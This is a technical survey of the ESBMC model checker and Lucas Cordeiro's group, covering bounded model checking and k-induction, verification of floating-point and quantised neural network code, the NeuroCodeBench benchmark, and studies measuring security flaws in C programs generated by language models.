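# Lucas Cordeiro on formally verifying neural networks and code written by language models

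## Lucas Cordeiro and how the ESBMC model checker works

Lucas C. Cordeiro is a professor of computer science at the University of Manchester and the lead developer of ESBMC, the Efficient SMT-based Context-Bounded Model Checker. ESBMC is an open-source program that searches other programs for violations of precisely stated properties, such as "no write falls outside this array". Sometimes it can prove that no violation exists. This approach, called formal verification, uses mathematical reasoning to cover all of a program's inputs at once, whereas testing runs the program on sample inputs. Cordeiro first developed ESBMC for embedded software, the C code inside devices. His group has since applied it to neural networks and to code written by language models.

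By his own account, Cordeiro worked for five years as a software engineer before he took up verification, at Siemens/BenQ Mobile and in semiconductors at NXP. He began ESBMC as a doctoral student under Bernd Fischer at the University of Southampton, and later founded a verification laboratory at the Federal University of Amazonas in Brazil, where he still has an affiliation. He was also a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford and a research engineer at the software company Diffblue before moving to Manchester, where he now leads the Systems and Software Security group and directs the Arm Centre of Excellence.

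He also has a commercial interest in the method. In 2025 he founded VeriBee with two colleagues, Richard Allmendinger and Kaled Alshmrany, and he is its chief technology officer. VeriBee sells FuSeBMC to small and medium-sized firms. FuSeBMC generates tests by combining ESBMC's engine with fuzzing (running a program on many automatically varied inputs). It came first overall in the 2025 results of Test-Comp, the yearly contest for test generators, though KLEEF beat it at covering branches. In *ESBMC*, a survey of the checker's history, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) report another gold medal in 2026. They disclose Cordeiro's conflict of interest and that the ESBMC team or its institutions produced 26 of the survey's 107 sources. VeriBee has not published its revenue or ownership shares.

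### From source code to one formula

ESBMC began as a fork of CBMC, an older checker for C from Carnegie Mellon University. CBMC translated a program into a formula of true-or-false variables and gave it to a SAT solver, which decides whether any choice of values makes the formula true. In 2009, Cordeiro, Fischer and João Marques-Silva replaced the SAT solver with an SMT solver, which answers the same question about formulas that contain numbers, bit strings and arrays directly. This can keep the formula much smaller. According to Dantas and colleagues, adding two 64-bit floating-point numbers takes thousands of clauses in the older encoding.

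In his lecture *Exploring Automated Software Testing, Verification, and Repair Strategies*, Cordeiro goes through ESBMC's pipeline stage by stage. A parser reads the source code, and ESBMC converts it to a "GOTO program", a simple intermediate form in which jumps replace every `for`, `while` and `break`. Each supported language, including C, C++, Rust, Solidity and Python, has its own front end, but they all produce GOTO programs and share the later stages.

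ESBMC then adds the implicit rules to the program as assertions. Before a write to `a[i]`, where the array has N elements, it asserts that i is at least 0 and less than N. Next it unrolls each loop by replacing it with k copies of the loop body, each nested inside the one before and guarded by the loop condition. No statement can then run more than once. Finally, it turns the commands into a set of equations by giving a variable a fresh name at every assignment, so that `x = x + 1` becomes x₁ = x₀ + 1.

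Call the equations C and the inserted checks P. The solver receives C ∧ ¬P, which asks for values that obey the program and break a check. The textbook form of the same query, with the steps written out, is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

Here sᵢ is the state after i steps, meaning the value of every variable and the current position in the program. I(s₀) is true if s₀ is a legitimate starting state. T(s, s′) is true if one step of the program leads from s to s′, and P(s) is true if the property holds in s. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and k is the bound. The formula is therefore true of exactly those runs that start in a legitimate state, follow the program for k steps and violate the property at some point. If the solver finds such a run, ESBMC prints it as a counterexample, with concrete values for each step. If the solver shows that none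 exists, no run violates the property within k steps.

An input that the user could choose is a variable whose value no equation fixes. One of Cordeiro's examples declares three unknown whole numbers, x, y and z, between 1 and 16,383 and asserts that x² + y² never equals z². The solver handles all of the roughly 4.4 trillion combinations as one formula. Any Pythagorean triple in that range, such as 3, 4 and 5, satisfies the formula and so refutes the assertion.

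Programs with several threads need a second limit, because the threads can interleave in a huge number of ways. ESBMC limits the number of switches between threads in a run, which is why its full name includes "context-bounded".

### What a bound misses

Take a loop that writes five entries into an array with room for four:

```c
int a[4];
for (int i = 0; i < 5; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

If ESBMC searches four iterations, it checks the writes at i = 0, 1, 2 and 3. All of them fall inside the array, so the formula has no solution and ESBMC reports no error, which is correct for those four iterations. If it searches five, it also checks the write at i = 4, where the check "i is less than 4" fails, and it returns that write as a counterexample.

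ESBMC can warn about this. After the last copy of the loop body, it places an "unwinding assertion", which states that the loop condition is now false. With a bound of four, i has reached 4, so the condition i < 5 still holds and the assertion fails. If the programmer corrects the condition to i < 4, the program passes both the array checks and the unwinding assertion at the same bound. This result is a full proof, because the loop can't run more than four times. Users can suppress these assertions with the `--partial-loops` option, but ESBMC then continues past an unfinished loop as though it had ended. Cordeiro labels this option "unsound" in his slides.

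Larger bounds require more computation, and Dantas and colleagues put the practical limit for very deep searches at around 500 steps, beyond which the solver can need too much memory. Some loops fail the unwinding assertion at every bound, such as the main loop of a server that handles messages until someone switches it off.

### k-induction and loop invariants

For such loops ESBMC uses k-induction, which extends ordinary proof by induction to programs. The base case is the bounded search described above: it shows that nothing goes wrong in the first k steps. The inductive step drops the starting state altogether. It takes any k consecutive states in which the property holds, whether or not the program can ever reach them, and asks the solver for a next state that violates it:

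P(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

If this has no solution and the base case found no error, the property holds for runs of every length, because the base case covers the first k states and the property holds in each later state if it held in the k states before it. ESBMC also checks whether the loops finish within the bound. If none of the checks is conclusive, it raises k by one and repeats, up to a limit.

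Cordeiro's slides show how large the gain can be with a loop that takes an arbitrary non-negative integer x and subtracts 1 while x is above zero, followed by the assertion that x equals 0. For a 32-bit number, unrolling alone would need up to 4,294,967,295 copies of the loop, but the inductive step needs hardly any. It starts from an arbitrary x, runs the loop body, and assumes that the loop has ended. x is then not above zero, and since it is non-negative, it must be 0.

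However, a true property can fail the inductive step, because nothing in that step rules out starting from states the program never reaches. Suppose x is an unsigned 32-bit integer that starts at 0 and grows by 2 forever. The property "x is never 7" is true because x is always even. But with k = 1 the solver may begin at x = 5, which satisfies the property, and the next value is 7. Raising k to 2 hardly helps, because the solver can then begin at 3, and it can keep stepping back through the odd numbers for any practical k.

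A loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass through the loop, does rule them out. Here, "x is even" works because it is true at the start and remains true after adding 2. Once the inductive step can assume it, x = 5 is no longer a permitted state and the proof succeeds at k = 1.

Finding the invariant is the hard part. ESBMC computes some invariants automatically through interval analysis, which works out the range of values that each variable can take at each point in the program. Dantas and colleagues report that the 2024 version of this analysis let ESBMC prove up to 7% more programs with k-induction. A range cannot express that a number is even, though, so interval analysis would not find the invariant needed in the example above. A person or a language model can propose it, but the solver must check it before ESBMC uses it, because a false invariant could exclude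 the states in which the bug occurs.

### What each verdict guarantees

ESBMC's possible answers differ a good deal in strength:

- A counterexample establishes that one particular run violates the property in ESBMC's model of the program. It gives no count of the other errors, and it can be a false alarm where the model and the real program differ.
- "No violation up to k" covers every input and every run within the bound. It guarantees nothing about longer runs.
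- A proof, whether through unwinding assertions or k-induction, covers runs of every length.
- "Unknown" means that ESBMC ran out of time, memory or permitted values of k. It is evidence for neither side.

Even a proof covers only the properties that ESBMC checked. According to its README, ESBMC checks pointer safety, array bounds, division by zero and any user-written assertions by default. It can also detect integer overflow, but that check is not on the default list, so a program can pass a default run and still overflow. A sorting function that returns its input unsorted will also pass unless someone has written an assertion about order. The proof also depends on ESBMC's stand-ins for library functions and on ESBMC having no relevant bugs. It sometimes does have such bugs, as the competition results below show.

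### ESBMC-Python

Python is the main language of AI development, and in 2024 the group presented a front end for it. Before ESBMC can turn `x + 1` into an equation, it must know whether x is an integer of a certain width, a floating-point number or something else, but Python determines this only when the program runs. ESBMC-Python therefore parses the code into a syntax tree, infers a type for each expression from the annotations and the surrounding code, and produces the usual GOTO program.

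This limits what it can check. The README lists support for Python "with type annotations". Dantas and colleagues write that when a type stays ambiguous, the tool either rejects that path or over-approximates it, allowing for more behaviours than the program has. Libraries also limit the tool because their functions need stand-ins. ESBMC's *Python* documentation describes one for the `random` module and lists known restrictions on a separate page.

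Relying on annotations can also mislead, as the README's sample program shows. It assigns two random fractions to variables annotated as `int`, and ESBMC reports a division by zero with values of about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁷⁷. That makes sense only if both values become the integer 0. Python ignores annotations at run time, so with the values ESBMC printed, it would keep the fractions, take the other branch and finish normally. The program can divide by zero, as ESBMC warns, but only if the random generator returns exactly zero both times.

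The evidence is stronger for ESBMC-Python's best-known find, a division by zero in `integer_squareroot`. This function is part of the Python reference version of Ethereum's consensus specification, the rules by which that blockchain's computers agree on its state. Many engineers had already reviewed the code. Dantas and colleagues report that the maintainers confirmed and corrected the error. They also cite the more than $115 billion staked on Ethereum at the time, but they don't estimate the harm this error could have done, and the amount staked is a poor substitute for that estimate.

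### How it compares with its rivals

For the years up to 2024, Cordeiro's page gives ESBMC 46 awards from the verification and testing competitions, while the survey gives 43 and the README 35. Because these counts differ, the organisers' scores are a better guide to ESBMC's standing.

SV-COMP, the yearly Competition on Software Verification, gives every entrant the same tasks, with 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each task. Beyer and Strejček (2026) describe the scoring in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*. A verifier earns 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for correctly finding a violation, and it loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. For many tasks it must also supply a "witness", a record of its reasoning that a separate program can confirm.

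ESBMC-kind, the configuration that uses k-induction, placed fourth overall for C programs at SV-COMP 2026, behind UAutomizer, CPAchecker and Symbiotic. It also placed fourth in 2024.

| Category (C programs) | Maximum | Winner | ESBMC-kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 60,609 | UAutomizer, 31,472 | 23,964 |
| Reachability of errors | 23,331 | CPAchecker, 12,866 | 11,037 |
| Memory safety | 6,529 | Symbiotic, 4,738 | 3,309 |
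| Concurrency | 5,656 | Deagle, 4,630 | 2,410 |
| Integer overflow | 13,281 | UParalizer, 11,049 | 9,109 |
| Termination | 3,734 | PROTON, 3,368 | 1,074 |
| Software systems | 7,140 | Mopsa, 2,746 | 14 |

ESBMC's best category is reachability, where the task is to determine whether a program can ever reach a marked error location. It came second there, with no wrong answers, and used 57 hours of processor time on the tasks it solved, compared with CPAchecker's 150. About a quarter of ESBMC's correct answers in this category, 2,456, earned no points because the rules required a validator to confirm the witness and none did. CPAchecker had 365 such answers. Within reachability, ESBMC had the highest score of any entrant on floating-point programs, 1,009 out of 2,371, which matters for neural networks because they usually compute with floating-point numbers.

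The 2026 results suggest that ESBMC's main weakness is software systems, the category that draws on real code such as Linux drivers and command-line utilities, where it scored only 14 points. It comfortably beat UAutomizer on reachability, which Dantas and colleagues, working from the 2024 results, had named as its main weakness against CPAchecker and UAutomizer. ESBMC did earn 1,608 points on one large set of driver tasks in the software systems category. But the category weights its 16 groups of tasks equally, and in three of the smaller ones ESBMC scored below zero, which only wrong answers can cause: −64 on overflow in BusyBox, −56 on memory safety in the GNU core utilities and −31 on a mixed set of memory-safety tasks.

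Cordeiro's group has had better results on industrial code that it studied closely. Dantas and colleagues report that ESBMC found 23 property violations that CBMC had missed in firmware for Arm's confidential-computing architecture, including one confirmed critical error. The Python front end has no independent benchmark like SV-COMP yet, since the 2026 competition covered C, Java and a specialised verification format. The programme of ETAPS, the group of conferences that hosts the competition, lists a talk on a Python subtrack for 2027.

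## Checking neural networks as C programs

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Researchers usually describe the network as a function f over the real numbers, and most tools for verifying networks analyze that function. But the code that runs on a device rounds nearly every result to fit into 32 bits or fewer, a sum can overflow, and a wrong index can read outside an array. Cordeiro's group assumes that a proof about f doesn't settle what the code will do, so it gives ESBMC the code.

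The properties usually have the form

x ∈ H ⇒ f(x) ∈ G

which means that every input in the set H must produce an output in the set G. The best-known case is adversarial robustness. An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, and a change too small for a person to notice can alter its choice. Robustness around an image c rules this out for all changes up to a size ε:

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⇒ arg max f(x) = arg max f(c)

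Here arg max is the class with the highest score. The property requires this class to be the same throughout the region, but the class doesn't have to be correct.

### SoftSign in 32 bits

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show with a one-line function how the code can depart from the mathematics. SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), is a cheap activation function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Over the real numbers it never decreases. This program, adapted from theirs, asserts the same for 32-bit numbers:

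```c
float softsign(float x) { return x / (fabsf(x) + 1.0f); }

int main() {
    float a = nondet_float(), b = nondet_float();
    __ESBMC_assume(isfinite(a) && isfinite(b) && a <= b);
    assert(softsign(a) <= softsign(b));
}
```

The solver may choose any value for `nondet_float()`, and the assumption discards every run in which its condition is false. The assumption corresponds to H in the general form above, and the assertion corresponds to G.

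The assertion fails. For a = 15.0 the function returns 15/16, which is exactly 0.9375. For b = 15.00000286 the denominator should be 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart. The sum falls halfway between two of them and rounds up to 16.00000381. The denominator has grown by more than the numerator, and the function returns 0.93749994, slightly less than it returned for a.

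A drop of 0.00000006 matters only if such errors build up across a network until they change its answer. A verifier has to reason about the code of the whole network to find out whether they do.

### Networks with fewer bits

Rounding errors are much larger in quantised networks, which store their numbers with fewer bits to run on small or fast hardware. Before working on quantised networks, the group checked networks that run on graphics processors. By 2019 it had used ESBMC-GPU, a version for Nvidia's CUDA language, to find adversarial inputs in networks built on Nvidia's libraries. In *EnnCore*, Manino, Carvalho and colleagues describe the publicly funded project that followed, which set out to verify network implementations and chose cancer diagnosis and electricity demand as its test cases.

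In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) first rewrite the network's C code in fixed-point arithmetic. A fixed-point number has k bits for its sign and whole part and l bits for its fraction, so every value is a multiple of 1/2ˡ. With k = 5 and l = 3, the code stores 3.25 as 00011 010, a whole part of 3 and a fraction of 2/8. Functions replace each addition and multiplication and round the result as the device would.

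Their example is a tiny network, ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), whose output must not fall below 2.7. Over the real numbers, the inputs 0.749 and 0.498 give 2.745, which is safe. With six fraction bits, the inputs round down to 47/64 and 31/64, and the output falls to about 2.69.

The exponential in activation functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), makes the formula very hard to solve, so Sena and colleagues next replace these functions with lookup tables. If a function's slope never exceeds λ on an interval of length L, a table of N evenly spaced entries has an error of at most Lλ/(N − 1). The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so between −20 and 20 a table with 1,001 entries keeps the error within 0.01.

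The property then goes into the code as an assumption and an assertion. A separate tool, Frama-C, runs an interval analysis and adds the resulting ranges as further assumptions. ESBMC then uses the SMT solver to search for an input in H whose output falls outside G. Frama-C's ranges made some proofs up to a hundred times faster but didn't speed up the search for counterexamples.

Two of the test networks were very small. One has seven hidden neurons and classifies iris flowers from four measurements. The other has 14 and recognises vowels in images of 5 × 5 pixels. Sena and colleagues wrote 52 robustness properties for them and checked each at 8, 16 and 32 bits. With tables accurate to two decimal places in the input, ESBMC proved 72 of the 81 iris cases and 22 of the 75 vowel cases, and refuted the rest. Most runs took minutes.

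These verdicts depend on the tables' precision. One vowel property failed with a one-decimal table and held with a two-decimal one. With three decimals, ESBMC ran out of memory on all 62 cases it had refuted before. Sena and colleagues replayed the two-decimal counterexamples in a version of the networks without tables, and every one was genuine. But replaying can't confirm the "safe" verdicts, and they accept that some of these could be wrong for the original network.

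The verdicts also depend on the number of bits. One property of the letter A held at every width from 7 to 13 bits. ESBMC refuted it from 14 bits upwards, except at two widths where it gave no answer. Lower precision can therefore remove an adversarial example as well as create one, and a proof at one width does not guarantee that the property holds at another.

A larger test used ACAS Xu, a standard set of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each that produce collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. ESBMC and Neurify, a specialised network verifier, both verified the same property on all 45 networks. Marabou, another specialised verifier, timed out on 13. ESBMC was faster than Neurify on 24 of the 45 when Neurify was restricted to one processor thread.

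This comparison makes ESBMC look better than it should, though. Sena and colleagues chose the property on which the specialised tools timed out least, which is fair to those tools but makes the test easy. More importantly, ESBMC's version of the networks used 28 bits for the whole part of each number and only four for the fraction, so every value was a multiple of 1/16, whereas Marabou and Neurify checked the real-valued networks. The result shows that ESBMC can handle a few hundred neurons in coarse arithmetic, but not which method is faster on the same problem.

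None of these experiments tested for memory errors. The ESBMC command that Sena and colleagues list switches off the checks for pointers, array bounds and division by zero, so their evidence concerns only the arithmetic part of the group's premise.

### CEG4N and the choice of bit widths

Checking a given bit width leaves open how to find a good one. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, automate the search with a loop:

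1. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidates by repeated mutation and selection, proposes a number of bits for each layer, from 2 to 52. It looks for the smallest total at which the quantised network agrees with the original on a stored set of inputs.
2. ESBMC searches the regions around chosen inputs for one that the two networks classify differently.
3. If ESBMC finds such an input, CEG4N adds it to the stored set and goes back to the first step, so that the next proposal must classify it correctly. If there is none, CEG4N returns the proposed widths.

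"Correctly" here means like the original network, which may itself be wrong.

Of the 14 runs that Matos and colleagues list, 12 finished. The ACAS Xu networks needed between 5 and 14 bits per layer, and small networks for classifying flowers and seeds needed between 2 and 4. All 12 runs succeeded with the optimiser's first proposal, so it never had to use a counterexample to make another. The experiments show that the optimiser and the verifier work together, but they don't test the "counterexample-guided" part of the method.

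CEG4N scaled poorly even on small networks. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, it finished only when at most ten pixels could vary. Both runs that let every pixel vary timed out, although the networks had no more than 35 neurons.

The guarantee that the quantised network classifies like the original is also limited to a region around one sample from each class. On the iris data, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 83.3% even though ESBMC had found the two networks equivalent. GPFQ, a quantisation method without such a check, reached only 23.3% on the iris data but did better than CEG4N on the smaller digit network, with 91.3% against 86.7%. CEG4N uses fewer bits only for the weights and the constants that each neuron adds. The C model still calculates in double precision, so the proof doesn't cover a device that also calculates with few bits.

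The group has two tools for repairing networks that misclassify inputs. AIREPAIR runs several existing repair methods on the same network so that users can compare them. QNNRepair finds the neurons most responsible for the errors that quantisation introduced, then solves for new weights that correct the failing tests without breaking the passing ones. This improves the network's results on those tests but does not guarantee anything about other inputs.

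### NeuroCodeBench

By 2023 the group had noticed that software verifiers gave wrong answers on neural network code, so it built a benchmark to measure how often. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) contains 607 properties of 32 networks, all in plain C. The benchmark became part of SV-COMP that November, and *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) used it in work on code repair by language models.

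Version 2.0 has 912 cases, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters (trained numbers). The property holds in 450 cases and fails in the other 462. The group knows the correct answers in advance, in some cases because it tried every 32-bit input and in others because it designed the network so that the property would hold or fail. The least reliable labels are 125 "safe" ones on networks from VNN-COMP, the yearly contest for specialised network verifiers, because the group had to rely on tools that reason about real numbers.

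Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024 and the competition's usual time limit. All the researchers work on ESBMC, but they left it unchanged for the test.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | Wrong proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
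| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, 11% of the verifiers' verdicts were correct, 3% were incorrect, and the rest were undecided. Whether CBMC or ESBMC did best depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Under SV-COMP's scoring, CBMC would have gained at most 437 points for correct answers and lost 1,936 for false alarms. But someone who can replay each counterexample and discard the false ones might well prefer CBMC, which found 305 real violations, compared with ESBMC's 86.

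ESBMC gave 162 correct answers: 124 on the 201 cases that involve a single function or layer, and only 38 on the 711 that involve a whole network. Those 38 mainly involved the smallest networks in their groups. ESBMC decided no cases on the control and probability networks from VNN-COMP, which have between 64 and 512 neurons. CBMC decided 257 whole-network cases correctly, with 48 false alarms.

One suspected cause was the C mathematics library. A verifier that has no definition of `tanhf`, for example, may reject the program or allow the function to return any number, which produces false alarms. Manino and colleagues therefore added the source code of these functions from two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH, and ran everything again. Their abstract reports no visible improvement, which is right for the number of correct answers. With MUSL, the average fell to about 10%. Three verifiers reached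 no verdict on any case, and ESBMC dropped to 147 correct answers and raised three false alarms, probably because it had more code to analyse. The errors changed more than the abstract suggests. CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to five, although PeSCo and CPAchecker made more mistakes.

The first version of the benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 1.0, had already revealed a serious fault in ESBMC. When Manino and colleagues ran older releases on the new cases, the 2023 release gave 295 wrong answers, 210 of which declared unsafe programs safe. They traced the increase in wrong "safe" verdicts to a faulty implementation of k-induction, which nobody had noticed before. The 2024 release gave no wrong answers. Other teams also corrected their tools before the 2024 competition, so the benchmark helped make verifiers more reliable.

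Progress since then is harder to see. ESBMC's correct answers rose from 162 to 231 in 2025, with ten errors, then fell by about half to 114 in 2026, with none. The latest version of the abstract describes "non-monotonic but constant improvements", which is generous given the drop in correct answers.

### Larger networks, idealised arithmetic

Specialised network verifiers can prove robustness for networks with more than a million neurons. Many replace each activation function with straight-line bounds and split the problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose. The group's paper *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction* (2022) describes a similar kind of simplification, which replaces a network with a simpler one whose bounds hold for every input and are exact around a chosen point.

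The drawback of verifying at this scale is that the proofs usually concern real-valued arithmetic. Manino and colleagues cite earlier research in which rounding errors were large enough to invalidate many such proofs. Their benchmark contains some evidence that real-valued and floating-point arithmetic often agree. When they converted 208 violated VNN-COMP properties into C, at least one known counterexample still worked for all but two of them. This result doesn't test the proofs, however, which can fail because of a single untried input.

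For now, an engineer can prove properties of either a large idealised network or a small piece of real code. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt the specialised methods to floating-point arithmetic, which seems better than waiting for general-purpose verifiers to become a thousand times faster.

### The programming-language argument

However fast a verifier is, someone must still state the right property about the right program. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that the field has neglected this task. The eleven co-authors include Guy Katz, one of the developers of Marabou, so the criticism also comes from people who build specialised verifiers.

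They describe several gaps in how neural networks are verified. Training may optimise for one version of robustness while the verifier checks another. The verifier then examines a translation of the network into ONNX, a common exchange format, which can differ from the code that runs. The network is also usually one component of a larger program, whose designers think in terms of aircraft or pedestrians, while the network receives lists of numbers.

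Much of their criticism concerns VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing the properties. It can refer to only one network at a time, so it can't express the property CEG4N checks, that two networks are equivalent. It has no compact way to handle images, and the one-line definition of robustness becomes a file of a couple of thousand lines. Neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX formally defines what its expressions mean, so it's impossible to prove that a tool interprets them correctly. A VNN-LIB property also can't refer to a dataset, although engineers want robustness around each of thousands of training images.

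Cordeiro and colleagues want a single language from which a compiler would produce both the training objective and the verifier's query. They also want tools that either verify the program that actually runs or show that a proof about the model also holds for that program. Two existing languages partly meet these goals. CAISAR can describe several networks at once and connects to many verifiers. Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers, but it catches mismatched array sizes before verification starts and can pass a proven property to Agda, a proof assistant, for use in a proof about the larger system.

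The argument about errors introduced between the stages is persuasive, and the vague definitions in ONNX are an obstacle to any proof about deployed code. But better languages won't remove the limit on the size of the networks that verifiers can handle. The NeuroCodeBench cases already state their properties precisely and in the same language as the network, and the verifiers still left most of them undecided.

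## Measuring vulnerabilities in code written by language models

ESBMC is much better suited to short, self-contained C programs than to neural networks, and a language model can write thousands of such programs in a day. Cordeiro and researchers in Abu Dhabi and Oslo used ESBMC to check programs written this way and measure how often language models write faulty code.

### The FormAI dataset

*The FormAI Dataset* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 112,000 C programs, all written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Repeated requests for "a C program" mostly produce trivial ones, so each prompt combined one of 200 tasks, such as a QR code reader or a scientific calculator, with one of 100 styles, such as "relaxed" or "mathematical". The prompt also asked for at least 50 lines of code that compiles, but didn't mention security. The researchers kept only the programs that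 the GNU C compiler accepted, which averaged 79 lines.

ESBMC then spent up to 30 seconds on each program and unrolled every loop only once. For each violation, the label gives the type, the line and the function. The nine types include arithmetic overflow, division by zero and several kinds of pointer error. Programs in which ESBMC found no violation are labelled "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k", where k was 1, and those on which it reached no verdict form a third category.

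ESBMC processed 106,139 of the programs and found violations in 57,389. That is 54% of the programs it processed, or 51.24% of the whole collection, which is the figure the researchers usually quote.

### Nine models and a longer search

In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) switched to k-induction with no limit on k to find errors beyond the first pass through a loop. They also allowed 500 seconds per program and added a check for memory leaks. Their dataset, FormAI-v2, has about 331,000 programs from nine models, or 310,531 after they removed near-duplicates.

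ESBMC found violations in 62.07% of these programs and proved only 8.27% free of the errors it checks for. It ran out of time on 26.99% and failed with an internal error on the remaining 2.67%. The most common violation, at 38% of the total, was using a NULL pointer, which points to no valid memory. Buffer overflows in `scanf`, C's standard function for reading input, were second at 28%.

GPT-3.5-turbo's own rate rose to 65%, so the overall rise from 51% to 62% doesn't mean that the newer models were worse. The longer search probably explains much of GPT-3.5-turbo's increase. In a trial on 1,000 programs with a limit of 100 seconds each, ESBMC found 421 vulnerable programs when it unrolled loops once and 468 when it used k-induction.

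| Model | Violation found | Proved free of checked errors | Timed out | Violations per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 51.3% | 12.4% | 31.8% | 23.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 52.7% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.1% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 16.5 |
| Falcon-180B | 62.1% | 6.5% | 28.7% | 29.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 8.4% | 25.9% | 25.4 |
| Falcon2-11B | 63.2% | 10.3% | 24.6% | not given |
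| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 63.9% | 9.5% | 24.1% | 30.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.1% | 7.3% | 26.1% | 29.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 67.0% | 11.6% | 16.3% | 43.7 |

These differences are not a good basis for choosing a model, mainly because of the timeouts. If every undecided program contained an error, Llama2-13B's rate would be 88%, about the same as Gemma-7B's. The ranking also changes with the measure. GPT-4o-mini has the fewest violations per line, but it comes last if we count only the programs that ESBMC decided, with violations in 93% of them. That ranking isn't fair either, since finding one error is usually easier than completing a proof. Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. All nine models are now old, so their rates are mainly of historical interest.

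### What the headline rates count

A program counts as vulnerable if ESBMC finds a single violation, however unlikely anyone is to exploit it. In the first dataset, 45% of the violations were buffer overflows in input functions and 12% were arithmetic overflows. In FormAI-v2, the shares were 30% and 9%. These are shares of violations, not of programs, and a vulnerable program in FormAI-v2 has about four violations on average. The papers don't report how many programs would still count as vulnerable without these two kinds of error.

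Some of the input errors are also doubtful. Tihanyi and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4 program that reads two numbers and adds them. ESBMC reports an overflow in the sum and a buffer overflow in each of the two `scanf` calls. The overflow in the sum is real, because 2,147,483,647 + 1 doesn't fit into a signed 32-bit integer. But the `scanf` calls use the format `%d`, which stores one integer and can't write past the end of an integer variable. If the user types too large a number, the C standard leaves the result undefined, which is a fault but not a buffer overflow. Reading text of any length into a fixed array with `%s` is a real buffer overflow, but the published counts don't separate such errors from the doubtful `%d` ones.

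The first FormAI paper claims that its method rules out false positives, because every report comes with a counterexample. The claim assumes that ESBMC models C correctly. While labelling FormAI-v2, the researchers found 17 bugs in ESBMC, including flaws in its k-induction. ESBMC's developers had fixed 13 of them by publication. The second paper claims only that the method "minimizes" false positives.

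It's also unclear how far the results apply to real projects. In a larger program, a caller may already have checked the input that a function receives, or two correct functions may fail when combined. Tihanyi and colleagues replied in 2023 that developers mostly used language models for small programs and snippets. That was reasonable then, but less so now that models work on whole codebases. In the second paper, they compared how often 32 C keywords appear in the generated programs and in BigVul, a collection of functions from open-source projects, and found similar frequencies. I put little weight on this, because the frequency of `if` doesn't show whether a program makes the right checks.

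The keyword count is also the only comparison with human-written code. The researchers didn't run ESBMC on a matching set of programs written by people, and ESBMC couldn't have checked BigVul's functions because they don't compile on their own. The 62% figure therefore doesn't show that language models write less secure code than programmers do. The first FormAI paper cites two experiments with people. In a Stanford study, programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to introduce security flaws, but in a study of 50 students the assistant made no difference.

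### A measurement from 2026

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested seven mostly newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave each model the same 500 prompts, divided equally among memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. They report flaws in 55.8% of the 3,500 answers, with rates from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The average depends heavily on the choice of topics, since the rate was 87% for integer arithmetic and 25% for cryptography.

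The fall from 62% to 56% may not reflect progress, because the two studies used different prompts, languages and tools. The same kind of mistake appeared in both. All seven models wrote `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for n integers, without first checking whether the multiplication could overflow. If it does, the program reserves too little memory and may then write past the end of it.

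Blain and Noiseux describe 1,055 of their findings as formally proven to be exploitable, which is too strong. Their tool, COBALT, first searches the code for suspicious patterns. It then uses an SMT solver to look for a value of n that makes the 32-bit multiplication overflow. Unless the pattern search has recognised a check on n, the solver will find such a value even if the rest of the program rules it out. ESBMC avoids this problem by including the rest of the program in the formula. Blain and Noiseux built working tests for seven findings, and six of the tests produced a real fault. They founded the company behind COBALT, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

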